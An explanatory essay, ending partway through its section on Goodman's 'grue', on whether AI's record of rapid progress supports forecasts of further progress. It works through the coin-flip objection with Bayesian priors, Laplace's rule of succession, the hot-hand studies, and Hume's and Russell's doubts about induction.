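# Does Past AI Progress Predict Further Progress? Trend Extrapolation and the Coin-Flip Objection

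## The argument from past progress and the coin-flip reply

Trend extrapolation means predicting a quantity by extending the pattern of its past values, as demographers do with populations. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters apply it to the abilities of the newest systems, especially large language models. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and that companies then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. AI systems have improved quickly for several years, and largely for that reason, many people expect them to keep improving. A common reply is that a run of successes doesn't predict what comes next, any more than a run of heads predicts the next coin flip. Whether this reply works depends on what the forecaster is extrapolating and what kind of process produced the successes.

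Much of the evidence for fast progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that benchmarks "have been falling as fast as we can create them". Exams written for people can serve the same purpose. In July 2025 an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Three years earlier, a group of forecasters with proven records had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, according to the philosopher Dan Williams in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026).

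AI has solved open problems as well as benchmark problems, whose answers are already known. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 mathematical papers, each solving a well-known open problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked on some of those problems and failed, ranked this as arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics (Häggström 2026, *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*). In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams thinks the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. All these examples come from mathematics, where checking an answer is unusually easy, so they are better evidence of how fast AI can progress than of how evenly that progress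 spreads across fields.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference from this record has four steps:

1. AI has improved rapidly.
2. The improvement has been regular. It has come year after year, through successive generations of models, rather than in one burst.
3. When something has behaved regularly for a while, and nobody knows of a change in whatever produces it, it will probably go on that way for a while longer.
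4. So AI will probably continue to improve.

People tend to leave out step 3, even though the argument depends mostly on it. Steps 1 and 2 are about the past, so measurement can in principle settle them, but measuring past models isn't enough to settle step 3.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives one of the simplest versions of the argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will likewise be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point OpenAI's series of models will pass human intelligence. He thinks the argument needs nothing more complicated than this.

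The argument from past progress needs a further premise, because a quantity can rise at every step and still never reach a given height. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, for example, always increases but never reaches 1. Alexander adds that progress will level off somewhere, but that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, including just below human ability. That's a fair challenge to anyone who is confident of a low ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is high. The claim that "at some point this will exceed human intelligence" is therefore firmer than ignorance about the ceiling allows.

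Alexander was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who rejects the idea of a single quantity that rises. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that what it can know depends on observation and experiment. If Pinker is right, a forecaster would have to run the four steps separately for each ability. Alexander replies that the abilities improve together, because across generations the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

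### Direction, rate and destination

"AI will continue to improve" can mean at least three things. The weakest is a claim about direction, that later models will be better than today's. A claim about rate adds that they will improve as fast as before. A claim about destination adds a specific capability and a date, for instance that AI will do every job a human programmer does by 2030. Later sections test each claim separately, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

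The destination claim requires an estimate of how far away an ability is, which the trend alone can't provide. Suppose the ability lies *n* doublings ahead on some measure of performance and each doubling takes *m* months. The wait is then *n* × *m* months, so six doublings at six months each would take three years. The wait would be six years if each doubling took a year instead, or if the pace held but the ability was twelve doublings away. Past data give an estimate of *m*, but estimating *n* also requires knowing which score on the measure corresponds to the ability.

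Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a destination claim when he said that if you "just eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are increasing, it makes you think that AI able to do roughly anything people can do will arrive by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, which quotes him, accepts that progress is fast but doubts that such AI is near, because there is still a very long way to go. In the terms above, this is a dispute about *n*. Destination claims are also usually about abilities that AI systems don't yet have. According to *What AI can currently do is not the story*, from the research group Epoch AI, extrapolation is a worse guide to such abilities than to tasks that AI systems already perform with some minimal competence, for which it is often the more reliable method.

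A forecaster can also get the direction right and the rate wrong. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He also gave figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI progressed faster than those figures implied. People who warn that a trend may not hold rarely have in mind that progress might be faster than the trend.

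Arguments about AI often slide between these claims, in both directions. Alexander lists occasions on which he thinks Pinker doubted that models would get any smarter, including a 2023 remark: "I doubt it will improve exponentially." This is a doubt about the rate of improvement, and someone could hold it while expecting every new model to beat the last. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi slides the other way in a statement that Häggström (2026) quotes and criticises in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. She starts by calling it baseless to think that AI will probably become smarter than us by 2030, then drops the date and finds no rational basis for concern that it will become smarter than us.

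Williams describes a cluster of views, common among people who work on AI and its safety, that he calls the "superintelligence perspective". People who hold it expect that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. He points out that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. He leans towards what he calls responsible AI scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that capabilities are growing rapidly, doesn't confidently predict that current methods are about to stall, and doesn't assume that human abilities rest on anything a machine couldn't in principle reproduce. But the sceptic expects AI to speed up its own development more slowly than people who hold the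 superintelligence perspective do, and expects superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, with more gradual effects.

None of that contradicts the claim about direction. Williams says so explicitly, and adds that he knows of no knockdown argument for the sceptical side even on speed and scale. Carlini also accepts the direction claim in an essay he wrote a week before he joined Anthropic. He asked readers to take two futures seriously. In one, models outperform human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. In the other, progress is slower and there is no upheaval, but models still get cheaper and their capabilities "continue to get better". Much of the public debate between believers and sceptics therefore doesn't dispute the direction claim. The coin-flip objection is more radical than most scepticism because it challenges the grounds for expecting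 any further progress at all.

### The coin-flip objection

The coin-flip reply is a stock argument without a recognised author. In its strongest form, it starts from a fair coin that has come up heads ten times. The chance of heads on the eleventh flip is still one half, because the earlier flips don't affect how the coin lands. Proponents argue that AI's past advances were likewise separate discoveries. Somebody had to come up with the transformer, the network design underneath today's language models, and somebody had to find out that reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model when it gets a hard problem right, would make those models much better at reasoning. In their view, neither discovery guaranteed another, so a run of past breakthroughs is no reason to expect the next one.

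Three terms make the claim exact. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before counting a particular piece of evidence. A posterior is the probability they give it after counting that evidence. And two events are independent when learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose that, before looking at AI's record, a forecaster gives the next generation of models a 60 percent chance of being a clear improvement. That is her prior. If the record moves her to 90 percent, then 90 percent is her posterior. The coin-flip objection is that the record should not have moved her:

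P(next breakthrough | past breakthroughs) = P(next breakthrough)

The vertical bar means "given". Anyone who accepts step 3 of the argument thinks that the left side is larger than the right.

Two things about the equation are easy to miss. It doesn't predict a slowdown. A person who accepts it should expect exactly as much progress as they would have expected without the record, and that might be plenty. It also doesn't tell anyone what the prior is. With a fair coin people know from elsewhere that the answer is one half, and nobody has a figure like that for AI research. (What follows when the coin's bias is unknown is the subject of the next section.)

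Some disputes that appear to be over the record are over the prior. One of Williams's general reasons for scepticism is that crazy things rarely happen, so a claim that the largest transformation in human history will occur within a few years should start with a low prior probability. That seems right for the transformation, but the argument has much less force against the modest claim that next year's models will be better than this year's, which isn't crazy.

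People often call the mistake in question the gambler's fallacy, which gets it backwards. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy expects too many reversals from a random process, in the definition of Dorst (2024), in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler’s Fallacy*. In the standard example, which the reference publisher EBSCO gives, someone who has seen ten heads in a row thinks that tails is now more likely. Tails is "due". The hot-hand belief is the reverse: a streak will go on, so a basketball player who has just scored several times will score again. The coin-flip objection accuses AI forecasters of a hot-hand mistake. If anyone in this debate commits the gambler's fallacy, it is the commentator who feels that AI has had such a long run of luck that a bad patch must be coming. (A commentator with an actual reason for expecting one, such as a shortage of chips, is doing something else.)

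The hot-hand belief is an error only when the outcomes are independent. The psychologists Ayton and Fischer, as summarized in Knowledge (XXG)'s *Gambler's fallacy*, suggest that people expect streaks from human performers and reversals from roulette wheels because they don't see human performance as random. AI research is mostly a human performance, so it would be natural to expect streaks from it whether or not they are there. Dorst, by contrast, argues that perfectly rational reasoners who are unsure how a process works, and then watch outcomes that are in fact independent, will mostly end up expecting too many switches, because the data rule out "streaky" explanations faster than "switchy" ones. Both errors begin with uncertainty about the kind of process, and that uncertainty is large for AI.

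### Independent, lucky or selected

Someone who says that AI's breakthroughs were like coin flips could mean that the breakthroughs were independent of one another, that they were lucky, or that only the lucky ones got noticed, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The closest thing to evidence for independence is a 2022 piece, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, which tried to extrapolate performance on tasks where models had been improving with size. It found that recent improvement on a task had "exactly zero predictive power" for how much the next model would improve on it. This is a real problem for forecasting the rate of progress on a single task, but gains can be unpredictable in size and still always be positive. For example, if each new model gained a random 1 to 20 points on a test, the last gain would not help predict the next, but every model would still beat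 the one before.

Carlini raises a worry that sounds similar and is in fact incompatible with independence. Reinforcement learning, he wrote in March 2025, might have been "just a one-off trick", or there might be a few more tricks with each harder to find than the last. If each is harder to find, then past successes do bear on the next one, and they count against it. The right comparison would be a bag with a limited number of prizes, from which people draw without putting anything back. Expecting a miss after a run of hits is perfectly sound with such a bag. (As for the one-off trick, reinforcement learning was one of Todd's four drivers, and in October 2026 he found it still working.)

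On the luck reading, researchers may have stumbled on methods that were unlikely to work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to granting this in *On being wrong about AI*. He says that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened, and that nobody understands deep learning well enough to foretell which capabilities will appear at which scale. But this is ignorance of the cause, and a process can be reliable long before anyone can explain it. Aaronson himself drew the opposite lesson from the one the luck reading supports. Once he saw the results, he "updated, hard", and went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

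A more measured version of the objection accepts that something has improved regularly, but denies that it was the thing people care about. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. According to *AI scaling myths*, these laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word. New abilities have so far come with scale, but no comparable law covers them, so there is no empirical basis for confidence that they will keep coming "indefinitely". But most forecasts are about the next few years, and a trend can last another five years without lasting indefinitely. This is still a better objection than the coin flip, because it targets step 2 and specifies which regularity is missing.

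On the selection reading, the record may be sound, and the problem is how it came to people's attention. If a thousand people flip a coin ten times each, about one of them will get ten heads, and that is the person others will hear about. *We're already living in a sci-fi world* concedes this about its own examples, noting that for every pair of Wright brothers there are thousands of failed moonshots. AI has had failures too. Carlini recalls Marvin Minsky's prediction in the 1970s of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and the expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, that later failed. Someone who points to language models today as the technology with the impressive record has chosen them because of that record.

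But selection can only affect results that came in before the choice was made. If someone singled out language models in 2020, the models' results from 2021 onward are a fresh test. A fixed benchmark helps for the same reason, since its makers write the questions before they know which model will answer them. Carlini proposes that doubters similarly commit in advance to a specific limit they think language models can't pass. He had set one himself around 2021, when it seemed obvious to him that a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

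## What a run of heads says about the next flip

The coin-flip objection assumes that everyone in the example already knows the coin is fair, so ten heads in a row provide no information about the eleventh flip. If someone doesn't know whether the coin is fair, the ten heads are evidence about whether it is biased, and therefore about the next flip. The strength of that evidence depends on what biases the coin might have had.

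### Ten heads, with and without knowing the coin

Certainty is the simplest case. A person who is sure that a coin is fair gives every other possibility a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Ten heads leave the next flip at 50 percent, and so would a thousand. (The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against ever holding a prior of exactly zero or one, except about matters of logic.)

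People know that coins are fair partly from physics and partly from past flips. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection of flips so far, in which 48 people flipped 44 kinds of coin 350,757 times and got 175,421 heads, or 50.0 percent. The coin-flip objection therefore relies on induction too, since a very long record of flips justifies ignoring a short run of heads. AI research has no comparable record showing that its successes are independent of one another.

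Now suppose that someone has a slight suspicion. She gives a 1 percent prior to the coin having heads on both sides, and 99 percent to its being fair. A two-headed coin always produces ten heads in ten flips, while a fair coin does so once in 1,024 tries. Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from a prior to a posterior, weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the result:

P(two-headed | ten heads) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91

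The probability she gives her suspicion has risen from 1 percent to about 91 percent. The next flip is certain to be heads if she is right and has a 50 percent chance of being heads if she is wrong, so the overall chance of heads is 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 96 percent.

Her neighbour sees the same ten flips but began with a prior of one in a million. His posterior is only about 0.1 percent, so he should still put the probability of heads on the next flip at very nearly 50 percent. He would need to see about twenty heads in a row before he found the two hypotheses equally likely. Both have reasoned correctly, and only their different priors leave her close to the trend extrapolator's position and him close to the coin-flip objector's.

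The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival hypothesis. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, but only about 1.2 times as likely from a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. A short run can therefore reveal a large bias but gives little evidence of a small one.

In AI, the equivalent of the two-headed coin would be a lasting cause that makes each generation of models better than the last. Companies spend large sums to make each generation better, so few people would put the prior probability of such a cause as low as one in a million. Someone who accepts the coin-flip objection needs a reason to put that probability very low.

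### When nobody knows the bias

Often there is no short list of hypotheses. The coin might land heads 30 percent of the time, or 77 percent, or always. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated this case in the eighteenth century by giving the coin's chance of heads a uniform prior, which means counting every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The result is the rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the next trial succeeds with probability

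(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Ten heads in ten flips give 11/12, or about 92 percent.

We can show this without calculus. We pick a random point on a line from 0 to 1 and let its position be the coin's chance of heads. Each flip is another random point, which counts as heads if it lands to the left of the first. After ten heads, there are eleven points on the line, and the first is the furthest to the right. These points leave twelve gaps, and by symmetry the next point is equally likely to land in each. Only the gap on the far right gives tails, so the chance of heads is 11/12.

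Laplace's example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 1,826,213 days long and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. People have ridiculed him ever since, but Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that critics usually leave out the next sentence, where Laplace added that the number is incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. His rule is for someone who knows only the record. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work, called the rule's probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise, but other knowledge can also lower them. Someone who learns that a coin came from an ordinary bank should lower their probability of heads from 11/12 to nearly one half.

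The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks. Before the first flip, it makes ten heads in ten flips as likely as five heads and five tails, with a probability of 1/11 each. For a fair coin, the probability of ten heads is 1/1,024. So Laplace's forecaster starts out ready to believe that a coin is heavily biased, which is unreasonable for a coin out of somebody's pocket. That readiness is harder to call unreasonable for a research field, because nobody has a stock of similar fields with known success rates. The 11/12 figure for AI is best taken as an illustration of how far a run can move an open-minded person, because another open-minded person could defend a different prior.

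### Ten more heads

The same picture of points on a line gives the chance of a longer run. After *n* heads, the probability that the next *m* flips are all heads is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After ten heads, the chance that the next ten flips all land heads is 11/21, or about 52 percent. The forecaster who was 92 percent sure of the next head is close to undecided about the next ten. Multiplying the chances for each flip gives the same result. The chance of the eleventh head is 11/12, the chance of the twelfth given the eleventh is 12/13, and so on up to 20/21. Each chance is higher than the one before because each new head is further evidence about the coin, but the product still falls to 11/21.

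*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) notes that, under Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* heads in a row the chance that the next *n* + 1 flips will all be heads is exactly one half. De Morgan calculated that if 100 instances have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining ones going the same way. Zabell calculated that Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises give only a 56 percent chance that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years.

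It makes little difference how finely someone cuts up the record. Ten good years in a row give 11/12, or 91.7 percent, for an eleventh. Counting the same period as 120 good months gives 121/133, or 91.0 percent, for another twelve. (Forecasters have run the same formulas on the years that have passed *without* human-level AI, where they favour another year without it.)

Many people have found the 52 percent absurdly low. It is low because the uniform prior spreads belief over every possible bias and so gives "this coin always lands heads" a probability of zero. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving that hypothesis a prior of its own. If half the belief goes to "always heads" and the other half is spread evenly over all biases, as in Laplace's version, ten heads raise the chance of the next head to more than 99 percent, and the chance of ten more to 96 percent. Wagenmakers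 and colleagues present this result as closer to common sense, and it probably is for a law of nature or a conjecture about numbers.

These are the results of all the priors after ten heads:

| Belief before the flips | Next flip is heads | Next ten are all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 50% | 0.1% |
| One in a million two-headed, otherwise fair | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% two-headed, otherwise fair | 96% | 91% |
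| Every bias equally likely | 92% | 52% |
| Half on "always heads", the rest spread evenly | 99% | 96% |

The third and fourth rows matter most for AI. People with those two priors nearly agree about the next flip, at 96 and 92 percent, but only one of them is confident of ten more heads. That person allows that something may make the coin land heads every time, while the other thinks mostly about coins that land heads very often but not always. AI forecasters who agree about next year's models can disagree just as much about models ten generations from now, and the record they share won't resolve the disagreement.

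Hardly anyone believes that AI progress has a cause that will never fail. Even Scott Alexander, whose argument from GPT-3 to GPT-9 is about as confident as these arguments get, expects progress to level off at some point. The fourth row is therefore the better guide to long runs, at least for someone who has only the record to go on. After a good run, confidence in the next step is easy to justify, but confidence in a long series of steps needs some further reason to think that the cause will last. Many claims that AI will have a particular capability by a particular date assume such a series.

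### Does it matter which flip came first?

The rule of succession depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Five heads followed by five tails, for example, is as likely as any other arrangement of five heads and five tails. The philosopher W. E. Johnson stated this assumption in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later built an account of induction on it. De Finetti showed that someone who regards a long sequence of trials as exchangeable must, after enough trials, expect future frequencies to be close to past ones. On this account, whether nature resembles a coin or an urn becomes a question of whether the forecaster thinks the order matters.

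The order of past results usually matters for a technology, though it usually doesn't for a coin. Suppose that one research field has had five good years followed by five flat ones, and another has had five flat years followed by five good ones. The rule of succession ignores order, so it gives both fields a 6/12 chance of a good year next. Almost nobody who knew the two histories would agree, because the first field looks as though it has run into an obstacle and the second as though it has found something that works.

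The formula assumes that all the flips are interchangeable, including those still to come. This matters even after ten heads in a row, which can be arranged in only one way, because the forecaster still has to treat the eleventh flip like the first. She is therefore assuming that researchers looking for the next advance are in the same position as researchers were ten advances ago.

There are reasons to think that they are in a worse position. One is Carlini's worry about a few remaining tricks, each harder than the last, which is like a bag of prizes that nobody refills. On its own, though, a limited number of prizes does less damage than one might expect. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered a bag with an unknown mixture of black and white balls, where every possible mixture is equally likely at the start. After ten black balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 11/12,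 exactly as in Laplace's version, and it doesn't matter how many balls the bag held, as long as some remain. Each draw uses up a black ball, but it is also evidence that the bag had plenty of them. (If people know from the start that there are just twelve prizes in a large bag, only the using-up is left, and every prize drawn makes another less likely.)

The second half of Carlini's worry, that each trick is *harder* than the last, challenges an assumption behind the 11/12 estimate. Broad's result requires people to draw blindly from the bag, but researchers try the easy and promising ideas first. The remaining ideas therefore get worse, and a run of successes won't reveal this until it ends. That would make 11/12 too high. But researchers also have far more money and computing power than they used to, and one advance can help produce the next, which would make 11/12 too low. We can't determine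 from the formula which effect is larger without evidence about the causes of progress.

### Successes that bring a goal closer

Even if AI's advances were independent, past successes would still bear on a forecast in one way under the coin-flip objection. An exchange on the internet forum LessWrong about "timelines", people's forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, illustrates this. One participant claimed that if a better model comes out and someone's timelines don't get shorter, then those timelines were probably inaccurate before the release or are inaccurate now.

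In the example, a coin has a known 80 percent chance of heads, and heads means that the next model follows the scaling laws. Suppose that reaching the goal takes three heads in a row. At the start, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. After the first head, only two more are needed, so the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Nobody has learned anything about the coin, and the next flip still has an 80 percent chance of heads, but the goal is one step closer. The same happens with a fair coin, where the chance rises from 12.5 to 25 percent. So somebody who accepts the coin-flip objection in full should still become more optimistic about a distant capability with every success on the way to it.

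One reply was that a new model can turn out worse than expected, better than expected, or just as expected, and that in the last case a forecast needn't change because it already accounted for the result. That is right, but a coin flip has no middle result, so every head raises the forecast slightly. Before the first flip, there is an 80 percent chance that the forecast will rise to 64 percent and a 20 percent chance that it will fall to zero, for an average of 51.2 percent.

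Another reply was that nobody knows the coin's bias. There is no established probability that the next model will follow the scaling laws, so each model that does is also evidence that later ones will, though it's unclear how strong that evidence is. Laplace's prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely, lets us separate this effect from the effect of having fewer flips left. Under this prior, the chance of getting three heads in a row is 1/4 before the first flip and 1/2 after the first head. The chance of getting two heads in a row from an untried coin is 1/3, so the rise from 1/4 to 1/3 comes from needing one fewer head, and the rise from 1/3 to 1/2 comes from what we learned about the coin from the first flip.

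The same reply objected that a model release isn't a yes-or-no event. A model can be better than its predecessor and still fall well short of what the scaling laws led people to expect, so "better than the last one" and "on trend" are two different events. Someone else asked what heads would stand for. If it means reaching a certain level of ability, then on this view a model that falls below that level provides no information. But a near miss does provide some, because it shows that the remaining distance is short. Still, anyone who counts successes has to define success, and a low bar will produce a long run of heads that reveals little about the harder events people care about.

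Working forecasters don't usually count heads. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his date for an AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. *We need Git for AI Timelines* attributes the 18-month change to four parameters revised in one update. Five days later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which in that essay's view arguably made some of the new values out of date. A tally that recorded the release as "heads" would have left out the information that mattered, which was how much better the model was.

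### One lucky coin in 1,024

The discussion so far assumes that nobody chose the coin because of its record. If people flip 1,024 fair coins ten times each, on average one will land heads all ten times by luck alone, and its next flip still has a 50% chance of heads.

A record can still be useful evidence when someone picked it out for being good. Suppose that 1 percent of the 1,024 coins have two heads. Those ten or so coins will all show ten heads, and so will about one fair coin. Someone who picks a coin *because* it showed ten heads therefore has about a 10 in 11 chance of holding a two-headed one. That is the same 91 percent as before, so choosing a coin for its streak doesn't mislead someone who has the right prior.

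A person who sees only the winning coin can get the prior wrong, because they can't tell whether two-headed coins in this collection are one in a hundred or one in a million. The best evidence about that is the coins that failed, which are like the failed moonshots in the history of technology. A related mistake is to report only the best stretch of a single coin's record. Somebody who flips a fair coin 2,000 times will more often than not get ten heads in a row at some point. A history of AI that starts with the successes of the 2010s and leaves out the disappointing decades before them may have the same flaw.

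One way to tell luck from a real cause is to keep flipping, since a fair coin has only a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads five more times. It also helps to have an explanation that predicts something besides the streak. Bartoš and colleagues tested an explanation of this kind. In 2007, researchers had worked out from physics that a coin wobbles when a person flips it, which should make it land on the side it started on about 51 percent of the time. An earlier test with 40,000 flips had been ambiguous. In the new data, 178,079 of the 350,757 flips, or 50.8 percent, landed on the starting side. The rate varied a lot from person to person, as it should if the cause is how people flip. It also fell as people flipped more, which fits the idea that practice reduces the wobble. Luck would not explain why the effect was close to the predicted size or why it declined with practice.

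(The flippers started each flip from the side on which the coin had just landed, so in this experiment a head was slightly more likely than a tail to follow a head. Even the standard example of independent events wasn't perfectly independent.)

For AI, the equivalent tests would be whether models improve by roughly as much as a proposed cause would imply, and whether progress slows when a company cuts back on that cause. Ten more good models would also be evidence, but they would take longer to get.

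### The hot hand in basketball

Psychologists have long used basketball to study whether people see causes in streaks that are only luck. Players, coaches and fans widely believe in the hot hand. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published a famous study of this belief, centered on a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Most took 100 shots from where the experimenters expected them to make about half. On average, the players made 49 percent of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45 percent after three or more misses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Gilovich and his colleagues compared shooting to coin tossing and called the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

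For three decades this was a textbook case of people mistaking luck for a pattern, and it gave the coin-flip objection some scientific backing. Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the method. It shows up with just three flips of a fair coin. For each sequence, look only at the flips that come straight after a head, and write down what share of them are heads:

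| Sequence | Share of heads among flips that follow a head |
|---|---|
| THT | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
| HTH | 0 |
| HHT | 1/2 |
| THH | 1 |
| HHH | 1 |
| Average | 5/12 |

The other two sequences, TTT and TTH, drop out because no flip comes after a head. The average is 5/12, or about 42 percent, though most people expect one half. The coin is still fair. *Is The Hot Hand Fallacy A Fallacy?* (2015) explains that the six sequences contain eight flips that follow a head, and four of the eight are heads. The bias arises because the average weights every sequence equally, however many of those flips it contains. HHH contributes two of the four heads but gets the same weight as HTT, which contributes a single tail.

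The 1985 study averaged over players in the same way. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50 percent chance of going in, should on average appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players appeared 4 points better, about 12 points above what coin-like shooting would produce. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for each player's own shooting percentage, the average advantage after three hits was 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. The corrected figures suggested a hot hand for 19 of the 25 players they could measure. Thirteen points is about the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in the 2015–16 season.

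They also ran a test that avoids the bias. They compared the actual order of each player's hits and misses with every possible order of the same shots. If order carried no information, the real sequence should look like a typical shuffle. It didn't, so these players' shots were not exchangeable.

The dispute has continued over data from real games. Scientific American's *Your Brain Looks for ‘Winning Streaks’ Everywhere* reports a 2022 analysis of some 400,000 shot sequences from two NBA seasons, in which the average player became slightly less likely to score after making one or two shots. After making three in a row, Stephen Curry, one of the best shooters in the game's history and a firm believer in the hot hand, did 7.5 points worse than the quality of his shots would predict. In games, however, opponents guard a player more closely once he starts scoring, a problem the Cornell experiment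 was designed to avoid. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a player's ability runs hot and cold, but the game data better show whether a team gains by passing to whoever scored last, and it seems not to gain much.

This history weakens the scientific case for treating skilled work as a series of coin flips, but it doesn't show that AI research has a hot hand. The same bias can also distort a direct test of AI's record, and it is worse in short records. Suppose that a company releases five models, and that each has an even chance of being a big step forward, independently of the others. Someone who calculates how often a big step was followed by another should expect an answer of about 41 percent. Breakthroughs would seem to make disappointments more likely, even though earlier releases have no effect on later ones.

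## Whether the past can support predictions about inventions not yet made

Laplace's rule and the other coin calculations assume that past flips are some guide to future ones. Philosophers have doubted whether anyone can justify that assumption. Some have doubted, more narrowly, that the past can support predictions about inventions, because nobody can describe an invention before somebody makes it. If either doubt ruled out forecasts of AI progress, it would do so no matter how good AI's record looked.

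### Hume's problem

The general doubt comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every inference from past cases to future ones relies on the principle that the future will resemble the past.
2. An argument for this principle must be either demonstrative, like a proof in geometry, or probable, like an inference from experience.
3. A demonstrative argument would have to show that a change in the course of nature is a contradiction. It isn't one, since anybody can imagine that tomorrow's snow will taste of salt.
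4. A probable argument would say that the future has resembled the past so far, and so will go on doing so. But that inference relies on the principle it is supposed to support, which makes it circular.
5. So neither kind of argument can support the principle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* stresses that Hume accepted that people draw conclusions about the future from the past. He wanted to know what those conclusions are based on, and philosophers still haven't agreed on an answer.

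Hume's problem of induction applies equally to every prediction from experience, including the forecast that AI will stall because earlier AI booms did, and the belief that a fair coin will stay fair. Someone who took it as a reason to ignore AI's record would also have no grounds for expecting a slowdown.

A 2017 dispute raised a similar point. The AI researcher François Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered that people would do badly in a universe whose future had no simple relation to its past, but that they don't live in one. Human brains work even on the Moon, because it has enough in common with the Earth. This is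 a fair answer to anyone who trusts induction about everything except AI, though it doesn't answer Hume, because it uses induction to defend induction.

### Russell's chicken

In *Principle of induction*, an extract from his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell grants that science has been remarkably successful at finding uniformities in nature, but asks what reason anyone has to think they will last. His best-known example is a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck.

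Suppose the man kills the chicken on day 100. The chicken has eaten on all 99 previous mornings, so by the rule of succession it should put the chance of food that morning at 100/101, or about 99 percent, which is higher than on any earlier day.

The farmer had planned all along to feed the chicken until it was big enough to eat, so nothing about nature changed on day 100. The story adds to Hume's argument by showing that a regularity can depend on a cause the observer can't see. Bayes' theorem shows why the chicken can't infer the farmer's plan from being fed. Suppose the chicken thinks the farmer is equally likely to be keeping it as a pet or fattening it for day 100. Both hypotheses predict food on each of the first 99 days with certainty, so 99 days of food don't favour either, and the chicken should still give each a probability of 50 percent on the last morning.

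The chicken could have learned more by finding out what happened to last year's chickens, or what the farmer sells at the market. Similarly, another good year for AI does little to show which of two hypotheses is right if both predicted it. Forecasters would often learn more by studying what the progress depends on and whether that can run out. They can do this much more easily than the chicken could, because people build AI and companies publish a good deal about what goes into it.

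(The story is no argument for pessimism. Farmers feed laying hens for years, and a chicken that expected the worst every morning would have been wrong 99 times out of 100.)

### Grue

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even someone who accepts induction still has to decide which pattern to extend. To show this, he made up the colour word "grue". If the cutoff date is 1 January 2030, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Someone who extends the green pattern expects the first emerald mined in 2030 to be green, while someone who extends the grue pattern expects it to be blue, based on the same evidence.

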